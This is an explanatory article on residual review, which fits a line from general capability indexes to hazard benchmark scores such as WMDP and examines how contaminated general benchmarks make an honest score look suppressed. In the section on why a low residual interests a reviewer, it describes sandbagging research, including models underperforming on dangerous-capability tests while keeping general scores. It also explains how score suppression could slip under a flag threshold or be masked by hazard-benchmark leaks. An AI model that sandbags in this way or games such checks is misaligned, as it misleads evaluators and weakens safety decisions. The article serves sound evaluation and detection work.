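# How contaminated general benchmarks make an honest dangerous-capability score look too low

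## How a dangerous-capability score is predicted from general benchmarks

AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish the results in safety reports, often called system cards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that developers and government institutes use these tests to trigger safety plans. Developers can therefore release a low-scoring model with fewer safeguards than a high-scoring one.

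An outside reviewer can check a model's dangerous-capability score against its other results. Models that do well on tests of broad ability usually do well on tests of dangerous ability too, so the general results give a rough idea of what the dangerous-capability score should be. When the reported score is far lower, the developer may have suppressed it, or the model may have held back. But the testers may also have done a poor job of drawing out the model's ability, safety training may have made the model refuse many of the questions, or the model may be weak at virology. The general scores may also be too high because test questions leaked into the training data, which would make an honest dangerous-capability score look suspiciously low.

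### General benchmarks and hazard benchmarks

A general benchmark tests broad ability in knowledge, reasoning or coding. A typical example is GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry written to be hard to answer with a search engine. A hazard benchmark tests a dangerous capability. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that answers them well has knowledge that a weapons maker or an attacker could use.

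Developers often report several hazard benchmarks together. For one developer, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, BioLP-Bench (a test on laboratory protocols), and the text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test (which covers practical virology lab know-how).

A model's hazard score is its score on one of these tests, and it measures real-world danger only indirectly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that convenes a working group on biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of a model, tests of its safeguards and tests of how much AI access helps people, and notes that none of them measures biological risk directly (NTI, 2026).

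### Many scores, one index

Single benchmarks make awkward predictors. Each is informative only over a narrow range of ability, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, and developers don't all report the same set. A capability index gets round both problems by fitting one number per model to all the available scores at once. The one that matters most here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on one formula:

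$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The left side is the fraction that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*. *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

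GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an index of about 142 on Epoch AI's public scale. In Epoch's data, it scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a competition maths exam, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The formula uses the same ability for both benchmarks, and only the difficulty and slope change.

The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them with a least-squares fit to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, and so would multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing every slope by it. They therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The units are arbitrary, and the public index uses different ones from the paper.

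For its index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, and drops models with fewer than four scores. Some scores on older benchmarks come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a model's value can change when other models' results are added. A reviewer who uses the index as a predictor should therefore record the date of the values along with the values themselves.

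### The prediction line, the residual and the flag

To predict a hazard score, a reviewer needs reference models, which are earlier models with a known capability index, *G*, and a hazard score, *H*, that the reviewer has reason to trust. The reviewer then fits a line through these models' scores.

Raw percentages make poor material for a straight line. Near the ceiling, each extra point takes more improvement than it does in the middle. The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), spreads the ends out again. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41 on the logit scale, and going from 89% to 99% is a step of 2.50. The reviewer fits

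$$\text{logit}(H) = a + bG$$

This is Epoch's formula in another form. If a hazard benchmark has slope α and difficulty *D*, taking the logit of both sides gives logit(H) = αG − αD, so *b* = α and *a* = −αD. The index must exclude the hazard benchmark, or the benchmark's score will help to predict itself.

In an invented example, the reference models give a = −14 and b = 0.1. A new model has an index of 150, so the line gives a logit of −14 + 0.1 × 150 = 1, which is a predicted hazard score of 73%. The developer reports 52%, which has a logit of 0.08. The residual is the reported score minus the predicted one on the logit scale, here 0.08 − 1 = −0.92.

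Whether a residual of −0.92 is large depends on how widely the reference models scatter around the line. The usual measure is the standard deviation of their residuals, the square root of Σe²/(n − 2), where the *e* are the residuals and *n* is the number of reference models. If this is 0.35, the new model is 2.6 standard deviations below the line. Under a rule that flags any model more than 2 standard deviations below the line, the limit is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 on the logit scale, or a score of 57%, so the rule flags the new model's score of 52%. A flag leads to questions for the developer but doesn't prove anything by itself.

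If residuals follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of honest models will fall below −2 by chance, which is tolerable for one test. But an honest model tested on ten hazard benchmarks has about a one in five chance of being falsely flagged at least once, assuming the residuals are independent, which is probably not quite true.

The standard deviation of 0.35 also understates the uncertainty for a new model, because the reviewer has only estimated the line, and frontier models lie beyond the end of it. The correct figure multiplies 0.35 by the square root of

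$$1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(G-\bar{G})^2}{\sum (G_i-\bar{G})^2}$$

where Ḡ is the average index of the reference models. With 20 reference models averaging 135 and a sum of squares of 980, the factor for a model at 150 is 1.13. The residual shrinks from 2.6 to 2.3 standard deviations. The model still draws a flag, but one at 56% would now escape.

On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing alone gives an average score of 25%, so a reviewer should rescale the score before taking the logit. On short tests, the logit is also noisier near the ceiling. With 100 questions, its standard error from chance is 0.20 at a true score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. If so, a relationship that is linear among the reference models may not stay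 linear above their range.

### How well general scores predict hazard scores

The line is useful only because different abilities are related, and a single dimension explains much of the variation in models' scores. Ho and colleagues compared the scores from their formula with the actual ones and found an average R², the share of variance explained, of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive.

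The other half matters more to a reviewer because residuals come from it. Most of it looks like noise, but a borderline second component separates models that are good at agentic tasks (tasks that take many steps with software tools) but poor at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. A colleague of the author recognised the first profile as that of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their residuals. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short, while on a benchmark of image-based geography several Claude models fell short and Gemini models did better. They read this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different things. A negative residual in virology could likewise come from ordinary differences in what companies train for.

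How well general benchmarks predict a hazard score depends on why benchmark scores rise together, which an Epoch AI essay leaves open. In the essay's "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, and a model can't be excellent at graduate biology and poor at virology without some special reason. In its "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, but happen to work on all of them at once because customers want everything. The benchmark data look much the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, a developer who skips the work on virology gets a low hazard score without concealing anything. The essay treats the Claude component as slight evidence for that world.

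Epoch AI also found correlations between pairs of benchmarks, with a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The median correlation between a single benchmark and the whole index is higher, at 0.90, with a low of 0.46, but each of those benchmarks is also an input to the index. Hazard benchmarks usually aren't, so the reviewer should expect a weaker correlation for them.

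The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The study gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and took the first principal component, which captured 71% of the variance, as a capability score. This score's rank correlation with WMDP was −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity. The correlations are negative because the study rescored its benchmarks so that higher always means safer, so correct answers on WMDP lower the score. Hazardous knowledge therefore rises with general capability.

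That is a strong correlation, but it supports a looser prediction than it seems to. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any two tests will correlate across a range that wide. Even at face value, 0.87 leaves a lot of scatter around the line, with a standard deviation about half that of hazard scores among all the models (√(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49, treating it as an ordinary linear correlation). Among a handful of frontier models with similar indexes, the scatter could easily be as large as the differences the reviewer wants to explain. The study's models are also long out of date, so nobody should reuse its fitted line.

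Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested prediction as a reviewer would use it, by fitting on earlier models and predicting later ones. Across 38 models and six general benchmarks, the first principal component, computed without the target benchmark, had a root-mean-square error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points for ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date. The team then used the Arena ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, including Cybench, a hazard benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. They projected a Cybench score of 55% to 66% for January 2026, depending on how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's ability. The errors measured on the general benchmarks do not apply to these forecasts.

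An index can also predict a measure that isn't one of its inputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with METR data, checked it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85. GPQA alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. So an index predicts better than most single benchmarks, at least for long software tasks, which are more relevant to concerns about autonomy and cyberattacks than to concerns about biology.

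For biology, a reviewer could replace the single hazard score with the Bio Capabilities Index, published by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It uses the same method as Epoch's index to combine a model's scores on several biosecurity-relevant benchmarks, from help with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that runs lab machines. With an index for both general capability and hazard, the fit needs no logit because neither number has a ceiling, and the noise of individual tests partly averages out. However, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their safeguards refuse risky biology questions. Such a model would show a negative residual even if it still had the knowledge.

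The evidence supports using a fitted line to decide which scores to question, but it would be rash to treat the predicted score as the score the model should have got.

### Why a low residual interests a reviewer

The most serious reason is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, either by the model itself or arranged by its developer. It produces exactly the pattern that a residual detects. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes experiments in which van der Weij and colleagues showed that frontier models can underperform on dangerous-capability tests while keeping up their general performance, and that the model or the people in charge of it can shape the scores at will. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had one team make some models sandbag and another team try to identify them. The second team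 could compare the models under test with a weaker model it knew to be honest. The prediction line makes the same kind of comparison on a larger scale.

Weak elicitation is a more ordinary cause, and probably more common. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools and surrounding software. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple setup, while the best public setup with the same model reached 62.2%. That gap is 1.2 on the logit scale, or more than three standard deviations in the invented example above. A developer who runs hazard tests with a simple setup and general benchmarks with a polished one can therefore be flagged without meaning to mislead anyone. The gap is still worth asking about, because the report would understate the danger.

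The third possible cause is selective reporting. A developer usually runs several hazard tests in several configurations and decides which results to publish. A low score can be accurate and still come from the prompt that drew the weakest performance, or from a run with safeguards switched on. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute addressed the safeguards problem in their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by disabling system-level safeguards on the closed American models they tested for comparison. CAISI says this was done to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capability. Further tests are needed to tell these causes apart, because the size of the residual doesn't show which one is responsible.

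### Whether anyone runs such a review

There is no public record of a regulator or auditor running residual review as a formal procedure, though several organisations have what they would need to do it. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reports overall and cyber capability in separate sections, with an appendix on item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes Epoch's formula. Its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), uses a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, an increase of 1.1 logits. Fitting a line between two such indexes would be a small step. CAISI uses its overall index to compare American and Chinese models over time.

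Outside reviewers consider general capability informally. In its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that its time-horizon measurements informed its "impressions of capabilities". Developers could make the comparison with much better data. For example, Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch's index on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

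The nearest published method comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose two senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers fitted a statistical model much like Epoch's to 192 language models' answers to individual questions from eight safety benchmarks. They then looked for language models whose answers don't fit their estimated ability, such as those that fail easy questions but succeed on hard ones. They set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of genuine models, and they describe that rate as a policy choice about how many models to re-examine needlessly. When they told models to behave with exaggerated caution on only some of the questions, the check caught at least 90% of the runs. When the instruction covered every question, it caught 35%, and a second check, which compares a model's ability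 with an earlier estimate for the same model, caught 84%.

That second check resembles a residual, except that it compares the model's score with its own earlier score instead of a predicted one. It needs an honest earlier measurement, which a reviewer of a new model won't have. The benchmarks also test refusal and truthfulness, and the sandbagging came from instructions in the prompt, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often the checks would catch a model trained to hide its knowledge of virology. As of August 2026, the working group that NTI convenes was still looking for best practices for even the basic interpretation of biology results.

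### Exposure, contamination and test-task training

Every step so far assumes that the general scores reflect the model's general capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the paper that developers can optimise a model for specific benchmarks without making it better overall. This can happen in a few ways, and a reviewer needs separate terms for them because the evidence for each is different.

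Exposure is the presence of test items, or close versions such as translations and light rewordings, in a model's training data. If someone posts GPQA questions on a forum and a developer's web crawl picks up the page, the model has exposure to GPQA. The term applies whether or not the developer intended it.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has been exposed to its contents during training in a way that can affect the model's score. If a question appeared once, without its answer, among trillions of words of training data, the model may do no better on it. If the question appeared hundreds of times with its answer, the model may have memorised the answer. Finding a test item in the training data therefore establishes exposure, but showing that the exposure changed the score requires further evidence.

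Test-task training is training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't include its actual items. For example, a developer might commission ten thousand new graduate-level science questions in GPQA's format and train a model on them. A search for leaked items would find none. The gain in score may combine real learning that helps with other scientific work and skill that is mostly limited to that style of question.

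A score's inflation is the part that comes from exposure or test-task training and does not carry over to other tasks. Inflation raises *G* but not *H*, so the predicted hazard score rises and an honestly reported one looks too low.

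## How inflated general scores create a false shortfall

The false shortfall can be large enough to trigger a flag. Its size depends on how much inflation raises the capability index and whether the reference models' scores are inflated too.

### From remembered questions to a higher score

Suppose a model remembers a share *f* of a benchmark's items. It answers these correctly with probability p_m, and would have answered them correctly with probability p_g, its genuine accuracy, if it had never seen them. Its score is

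$$p = (1-f)\,p_g + f\,p_m = p_g + f\,(p_m - p_g)$$

so exposure adds f(p_m − p_g). A model with a genuine accuracy of 75% that remembers half the items, and gets 95% of those right, scores 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 85%. With perfect recall, it would reach 85% by remembering 40% of the items.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard for the model as the rest, but they may well be easier. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard questions in controlled settings and these circulate less. A model gains little from memorizing the answer to a question it could answer anyway. If it would have got 90% of the leaked items right unaided, perfect recall of 40% of the test adds 4 points instead of 10.

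The amount of leaked material poorly predicts how much a score is inflated. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on six whole benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on clean data, but the gain was 18 points on one maths exam and zero on another.

The formula doesn't cover test-task training, but that also raises the general scores, and from there the arithmetic is the same.

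### From a higher score to a negative residual

If inflation raises the capability index *G* by *d*, the line predicts *a* + *b*(*G* + *d*) instead of *a* + *bG*, which is *bd* higher on the logit scale. The hazard score hasn't changed, so the residual falls by *bd*.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Here the index *G* is the mean logit of four general benchmarks, the line has a = −1.0 and b = 0.9, and the reference models' residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25. The developer of Model X reports 80%, 85%, 75% and 90% on the four benchmarks. The second and fourth benchmarks leaked, and without the leaks Model X would have scored 75% and 82% on them.

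| General benchmark | Reported score | Logit | Genuine score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1.386 | 80% | 1.386 |
| Second | 85% | 1.735 | 75% | 1.099 |
| Third | 75% | 1.099 | 75% | 1.099 |
| Fourth | 90% | 2.197 | 82% | 1.516 |
| Mean (*G*) | | 1.604 | | 1.275 |

A reviewer who knows only the reported scores gets a predicted logit of −1.0 + 0.9 × 1.604 = 0.444, or a hazard score of 60.9%. The developer reports 47%, which has a logit of −0.120. The residual is −0.564, or −2.26 standard deviations, and the rule of 2 standard deviations flags the model. (This leaves aside the extra uncertainty for a new model, which would shrink the figure a little.)

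With the genuine scores, the predicted logit is −1.0 + 0.9 × 1.275 = 0.148, or 53.7%. The residual is −0.268, or −1.07 standard deviations. About one honest model in seven falls at least that far below the line, so a residual of this size needs no explanation. Inflation raised the index by 0.329 and lowered the residual by 0.9 × 0.329 = 0.296, slightly more than half of the apparent shortfall.

Model X was flagged because it was already somewhat below the line for ordinary reasons, and the leaks pushed it further down. The leaks alone wouldn't have been enough, since a model exactly on the line needs an inflation of 0.56 to fall 2 standard deviations below it, and Model X had only 0.329. If residuals follow a normal distribution, inflation of this size raises an honest model's chance of a false flag on one hazard test from 2.3% to about 21%.

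The risk of a false flag grows quickly with the number of hazard tests, because the same inflated index goes into every prediction. With ten tests like this one and independent residuals, the chance of at least one false flag rises from about 20% to about 90%. A leak in the general benchmarks also lowers all the residuals together, so a reviewer who sees low scores in virology, chemistry and cybersecurity may think each result confirms the others and suspect the developer of suppressing all three.

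### Why a few points matter more near the ceiling

In the example, adding 8 points to the fourth benchmark raised its logit by 0.68, while adding 10 points to the second raised its logit by 0.64. A rise of 8 points from 50% would have added only 0.32. The logit depends on the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so near the ceiling a few more right answers raise it a lot because they remove a large share of the wrong ones. On a test of 100 questions, two more right answers take a score from 97% to 99% and remove two thirds of the wrong ones. That raises the benchmark's logit by 1.12, the four-benchmark index by 0.28 and the predicted logit by 0.25, which is one standard deviation.

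A perfect score is even worse, because its logit is infinite. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a one-number capability scale from logits to track the price of AI services, lowers perfect scores to 99.9% before taking logits. Under that rule, going from 99% to 100% on one of the four benchmarks would lower the residual by 2.1 standard deviations. Memorizing one question in a hundred could then be enough to flag a model that was exactly on the line. Anyone who averages logits should leave out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved. *The Price of Intelligence* similarly excludes benchmarks that no longer separate recent models when it picks the ten that anchor its scale.

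Strong models have less room to gain from a leak, so its effect is easy to underestimate. Perfect recall of 40% of the items adds 20 points to a genuine score of 50%, 10 points to one of 75%, and only 2 points to one of 95%. On the logit scale, the gains are 0.85, 0.64 and 0.53. In general, perfect recall of a share *f* multiplies the number of errors by 1 − *f*, so it raises the logit by at least −ln(1 − *f*), however good the model is. A reviewer who dismisses a 2-point gain as small may therefore be ignoring an effect that, on the logit scale, is more than half as large as a 20-point gain in a weaker model.

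The simple mean of logits is easy to calculate by hand, but it is more fragile than the indexes fitted by Ho and colleagues and by Epoch AI. The original fit by Ho and colleagues minimises squared errors in the raw scores, so an extra point near the ceiling, where the logistic curve is flat, has little influence on the estimated ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian fit that has since replaced it. This fit assumes less noise in scores near 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation proportional to √(μ(1−μ)) for an expected score μ. That formula implies that an extra point has roughly the same influence on the estimate anywhere on the scale. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index, so nearly solved benchmarks can't determine its value on their own.

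### Why a broad index dilutes a single leak

If an index is the plain average of *k* benchmarks, a leak that raises one benchmark's logit by *L* raises the index by only *L/k*. If only the fourth benchmark in the example had leaked, the index would have risen by 0.681/4 = 0.17, and the residual would have fallen by 0.61 standard deviations. Averaged over the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Overview* lists for its index, the same leak would lower the residual by 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to notice.

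However, few models have scores on all 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used data with only about seven scores per model. With seven benchmarks, the leak creates a false shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations, and with the minimum of four, the shortfall is again 0.61. The model under review is newly released and will often have only a handful of scores. A reviewer should therefore count the scores behind that model's index rather than the benchmarks in the whole index.

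Benchmarks also carry unequal weight in Epoch AI's fit, where a steeper slope gives a benchmark more influence per point. Epoch AI gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult, so ten extra points on ARC-AGI would affect the fit about two and a half times as much as ten on WeirdML if both were equally noisy. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Building several benchmarks from the same pool of questions would have a similar effect, so if that pool leaked, the effect on the fit would be diluted far less than the number of benchmarks suggests.

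Averaging across benchmarks dilutes inflation least when it comes from test-task training, which can lift many benchmarks at once. If four benchmarks each gain 0.3, their average also gains 0.3. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared older and newer language models on two question-answering benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models showed no unfair advantage on the original versions. When the researchers reworded the benchmarks as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the newer models pulled ahead, most likely because they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

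Some of that skill would carry over to a multiple-choice hazard benchmark such as WMDP, and that part isn't inflation. If training raises the general index by *d* and the hazard logit by *h*, the residual changes by *h* − *bd*. Practice at multiple-choice questions might therefore make the WMDP result predicted from the general score only slightly too high, but make the prediction much too high for a cybersecurity test in which the model has to break into a machine.

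### When the reference models are inflated too

Everything so far assumes that Model X's general scores are inflated and the reference models' scores are not. That assumption is convenient for the developer and hard to defend as a default. Researchers could document contamination in the open model Olmo 3 because its makers were unusually transparent about how they developed it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) warns against concluding that Olmo 3's contamination is unusual. The reference models may be just as contaminated, but nobody outside the companies that built them can inspect their training data.

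Suppose every reference model carries the same inflation as Model X, 0.329 on the index. On a plot of hazard logit against index, all their points sit 0.329 too far to the right. The fitted line moves with them and keeps its slope. If a = −1.0 comes from the inflated scores, a line through the genuine ones would have an intercept of −1.0 + 0.296 = −0.704. Both lines give Model X the same prediction:

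$$-1.0 + 0.9 \times 1.604 = 0.444 \qquad\qquad -0.704 + 0.9 \times 1.275 = 0.444$$

The residual is −0.564 either way, and the flag is correct. The line has absorbed the inflation.

Correcting Model X alone is a mistake. A reviewer who puts its genuine index of 1.275 into the line fitted to inflated models gets a prediction of 53.7% and a residual of −1.07 standard deviations, and ends the review. A developer's accurate account of its own model's contamination could therefore lead the reviewer to dismiss a real anomaly. The reviewer needs the corrected residual, calculated after removing inflation from both the reviewed model and the reference models.

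If only the reference models are inflated, the error is in the opposite direction. Model X's reported index of 1.275 is then genuine, but the line is fitted to inflated scores, so it predicts a hazard score of 53.7% instead of the correct 60.9%. The threshold for a flag falls from 48.6% to 41.3%, and a score of 47% is not flagged when it should be. A developer could avoid a flag by suppressing a score to anywhere between those two thresholds.

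| Who carries the inflation of 0.329 | Reported index of Model X | Residual from reported scores | Corrected residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X only | 1.604 | −2.26 SD | −1.07 SD |
| Model X and all reference models | 1.604 | −2.26 SD | −2.26 SD |
| Reference models only | 1.275 | −1.07 SD | −2.26 SD |

The top two rows have the same reported figures but lead to opposite conclusions, and only information about the reference models can tell the two cases apart. If the reviewed model's general score is inflated by d_X and every reference model's by d_R, the error in the residual is −b(d_X − d_R), so only the difference in inflation matters.

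Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied this problem in medicine, where doctors may measure a risk factor differently from the researchers who built the prediction model. For example, they may use a blood glucose monitor that another manufacturer has calibrated differently. In the study's simulations, predicted risks still matched actual risks as long as the measurement error was the same in both settings. When the new measurements were all too high by the same amount, the model overestimated the risk.

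The shift barely affected the model's ability to rank patients by risk. With equal noise in both settings, a shift of 0.25 made the predicted log-odds too high by about 0.15 on average, but the ranking statistic stayed at 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, if all new AI models' general scores are inflated by the same amount, their general and hazard scores will correlate as strongly as before. The strong correlation that Ren and colleagues found between general capability and WMDP therefore doesn't show that the predictions are at the right level.

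An analysis of two maths benchmarks shows how a fitted line can hide inflation shared by all models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted the logit of models' scores on AIME 2025, a competition exam, to the logit of their scores on MATH-500. They added a term for models released after the exam appeared in February 2025, since only those could have trained on its questions. Every model they analysed was newer than MATH-500, and they note that inflation on that benchmark could affect all the points. If it affected them equally, the intercept would absorb it and the analysis would not detect it.

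### Which models are likely to be more inflated

A benchmark's publication date can help a reviewer judge the risk of a false shortfall. A model trained before the benchmark existed can't have seen its items, unless the benchmark reused older material. If the reference models are older than the benchmark and the reviewed model is newer, only the reviewed model could have been exposed, and a false shortfall is a serious possibility. If all the models came after the benchmark, the dates give the reviewer no reason to expect a difference in exposure.

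Dates are less informative about test-task training, but there is evidence that it increased over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split 56 base models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. For the same training compute, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, and the differences almost disappeared. Anyone using a line fitted to the older models would have inferred general ability that the newer ones mostly didn't have.

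Those models are three years old, and the trend may have reversed. Developers may now clean their data more carefully, or they may spend far more on practice tasks. But the study shows that two generations of models can differ by enough to matter. Near the middle of the scale, 7 points is about 0.28 logits, close to the inflation in the example. Differences within one generation matter too. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index overestimates some models, which would not be a problem for residual review if it overestimated all of them equally.

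### When inflation varies among the reference models

The reference models' indexes are probably inflated by different amounts, because some developers filter their training data carefully and others don't. The intercept absorbs the average inflation, as before, but the variation around that average makes the line flatter.

A model can have a high reported index because it is able or because it is inflated. The inflated ones have lower hazard scores than their index suggests, and they pull down the right-hand end of the line. In the same way, models with little inflation tend to sit further left and to have higher hazard scores than their index suggests, so they pull up the left-hand end. If inflation is independent of ability, the estimated slope is

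$$b_{\text{estimated}} = b \times \frac{\text{var}(G)}{\text{var}(G) + \text{var}(\text{inflation})}$$

where *G* is now the genuine index. *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on measurement error in medical research, gives the same formula for a risk factor measured with random error. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for genuine ability and 0.2 for inflation, the fraction is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, and a true slope of 0.9 comes out as 0.78.

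The flatter line underestimates the hazard scores of the strongest models. For a model whose genuine ability is one unit above the reference models' average and whose inflation is average, the line predicts a logit 0.12 too low, which makes a suppressed score easier to miss. The variation in inflation also widens the scatter around the line. If the residuals would have had a standard deviation of 0.25 with clean scores, they now have one of 0.30, and a hazard score has to fall 0.60 below the line instead of 0.50 to be flagged. Uneven contamination among the reference models therefore weakens the method even if the reviewed model has none.

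If the reviewed model's inflation is as unpredictable as that of the reference models, the flatter line is the right one to use with its reported scores, so the reviewer should not always restore the true slope. A high reported index is probably partly due to inflation, and the flatter slope allows for that. But if the reviewer removes the inflation from the reviewed model's scores and keeps the flatter line, the model's ability is discounted for inflation that is no longer in the scores.

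The formula also holds only if inflation is unrelated to ability. If the most capable models came from the developers who trained hardest for benchmarks, inflation would rise with ability. In the simplest case, every model's inflation is the same fraction of its genuine index. The line then has a lower slope but no extra scatter, and it still predicts correctly for new models with the same pattern. For a less inflated model of equal ability, the prediction would be too low. Luijken and colleagues found a different error when new measurements were noisier than the old ones, with predictions becoming too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones. For AI models, that would mean too many false shortfalls among those with the highest general scores.

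### When the hazard benchmark leaked

Hazard benchmarks can also leak. For instance, anyone can download WMDP. Exposure to hazard items raises the reported hazard score without changing the prediction, so the residual goes up.

Suppose Model X has also memorized the answers to a quarter of the hazard items. Its score rises from 47% to 0.47 + 0.25 × 0.53 = 60%, almost exactly what the line predicts from its inflated general scores. The residual is close to zero, so the reviewer sees nothing unusual, although three of the model's five benchmarks have leaked. The two kinds of leak could easily occur together, since a developer that doesn't filter general benchmarks out of its training data may not filter out hazard benchmarks either.

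The same leak could hide real suppression. Suppose a model would honestly have scored 61%, but its developer arranged for it to score 47%. If the suppression didn't affect remembered answers, they could bring the score back up to 60%. Residual review would then miss the manipulation, and the published score would be close to the honest one only because the two distortions nearly cancelled.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this inflation on the two maths exams. If AIME 2025 scores were inflated, newer models would have scored higher on it than their MATH-500 results predicted. Across 90 models, they found a small upward shift that could have been chance (p = 0.15), and they don't rule out modest contamination. A reviewer could run the same comparison on a hazard benchmark, using models released before and after its publication, but would need far more hazard scores than developers usually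 publish.

If the reference models had seen the hazard items and the reviewed model hadn't, the line itself would be too high. Writing h_X and h_R for the amounts by which exposure raises the hazard logits of the reviewed and reference models, the full error in the residual is

$$(h_X - h_R) - b\,(d_X - d_R)$$

A developer that removes dangerous biology questions from its training data could therefore be flagged because earlier developers left them in. With h_R = 0.3 and no other inflation, a clean and honest model looks 1.2 standard deviations worse than it is. This is about the same as the false shortfall Model X got from its two leaked general benchmarks, but here an audit of the general benchmarks would find nothing wrong.

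## How many points exposure adds in experiments

A reviewer can rarely tell how much a model's general scores are inflated, but controlled experiments show what sizes are plausible. Researchers train two copies of a model identically, except that they include test items in one copy's training data, and then compare the scores. The difference has ranged from zero to almost 100 points, depending mostly on how heavily they exposed the model to the test items and how many it could already answer.

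### Tasks that a model can solve only through exposure

On an ordinary benchmark, it's hard to tell whether a right answer came from ability or memory. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that nobody can solve without a leaked fact. Each task is a short program with one value missing, such as the threshold in a database query. The model sees the task, an arbitrary key and four candidate values. A private registry links the key to the correct value, and nothing in the task reveals the link. Software then inserts the model's choice and runs the program on hidden test data. Singh tried all four candidates beforehand and kept a task only if exactly one passed every hidden test and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them.

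There are 2,048 of these tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Singh calls them families because each also has a reworded version and a version with a changed structure, in which the tables, columns or data fields have new names.

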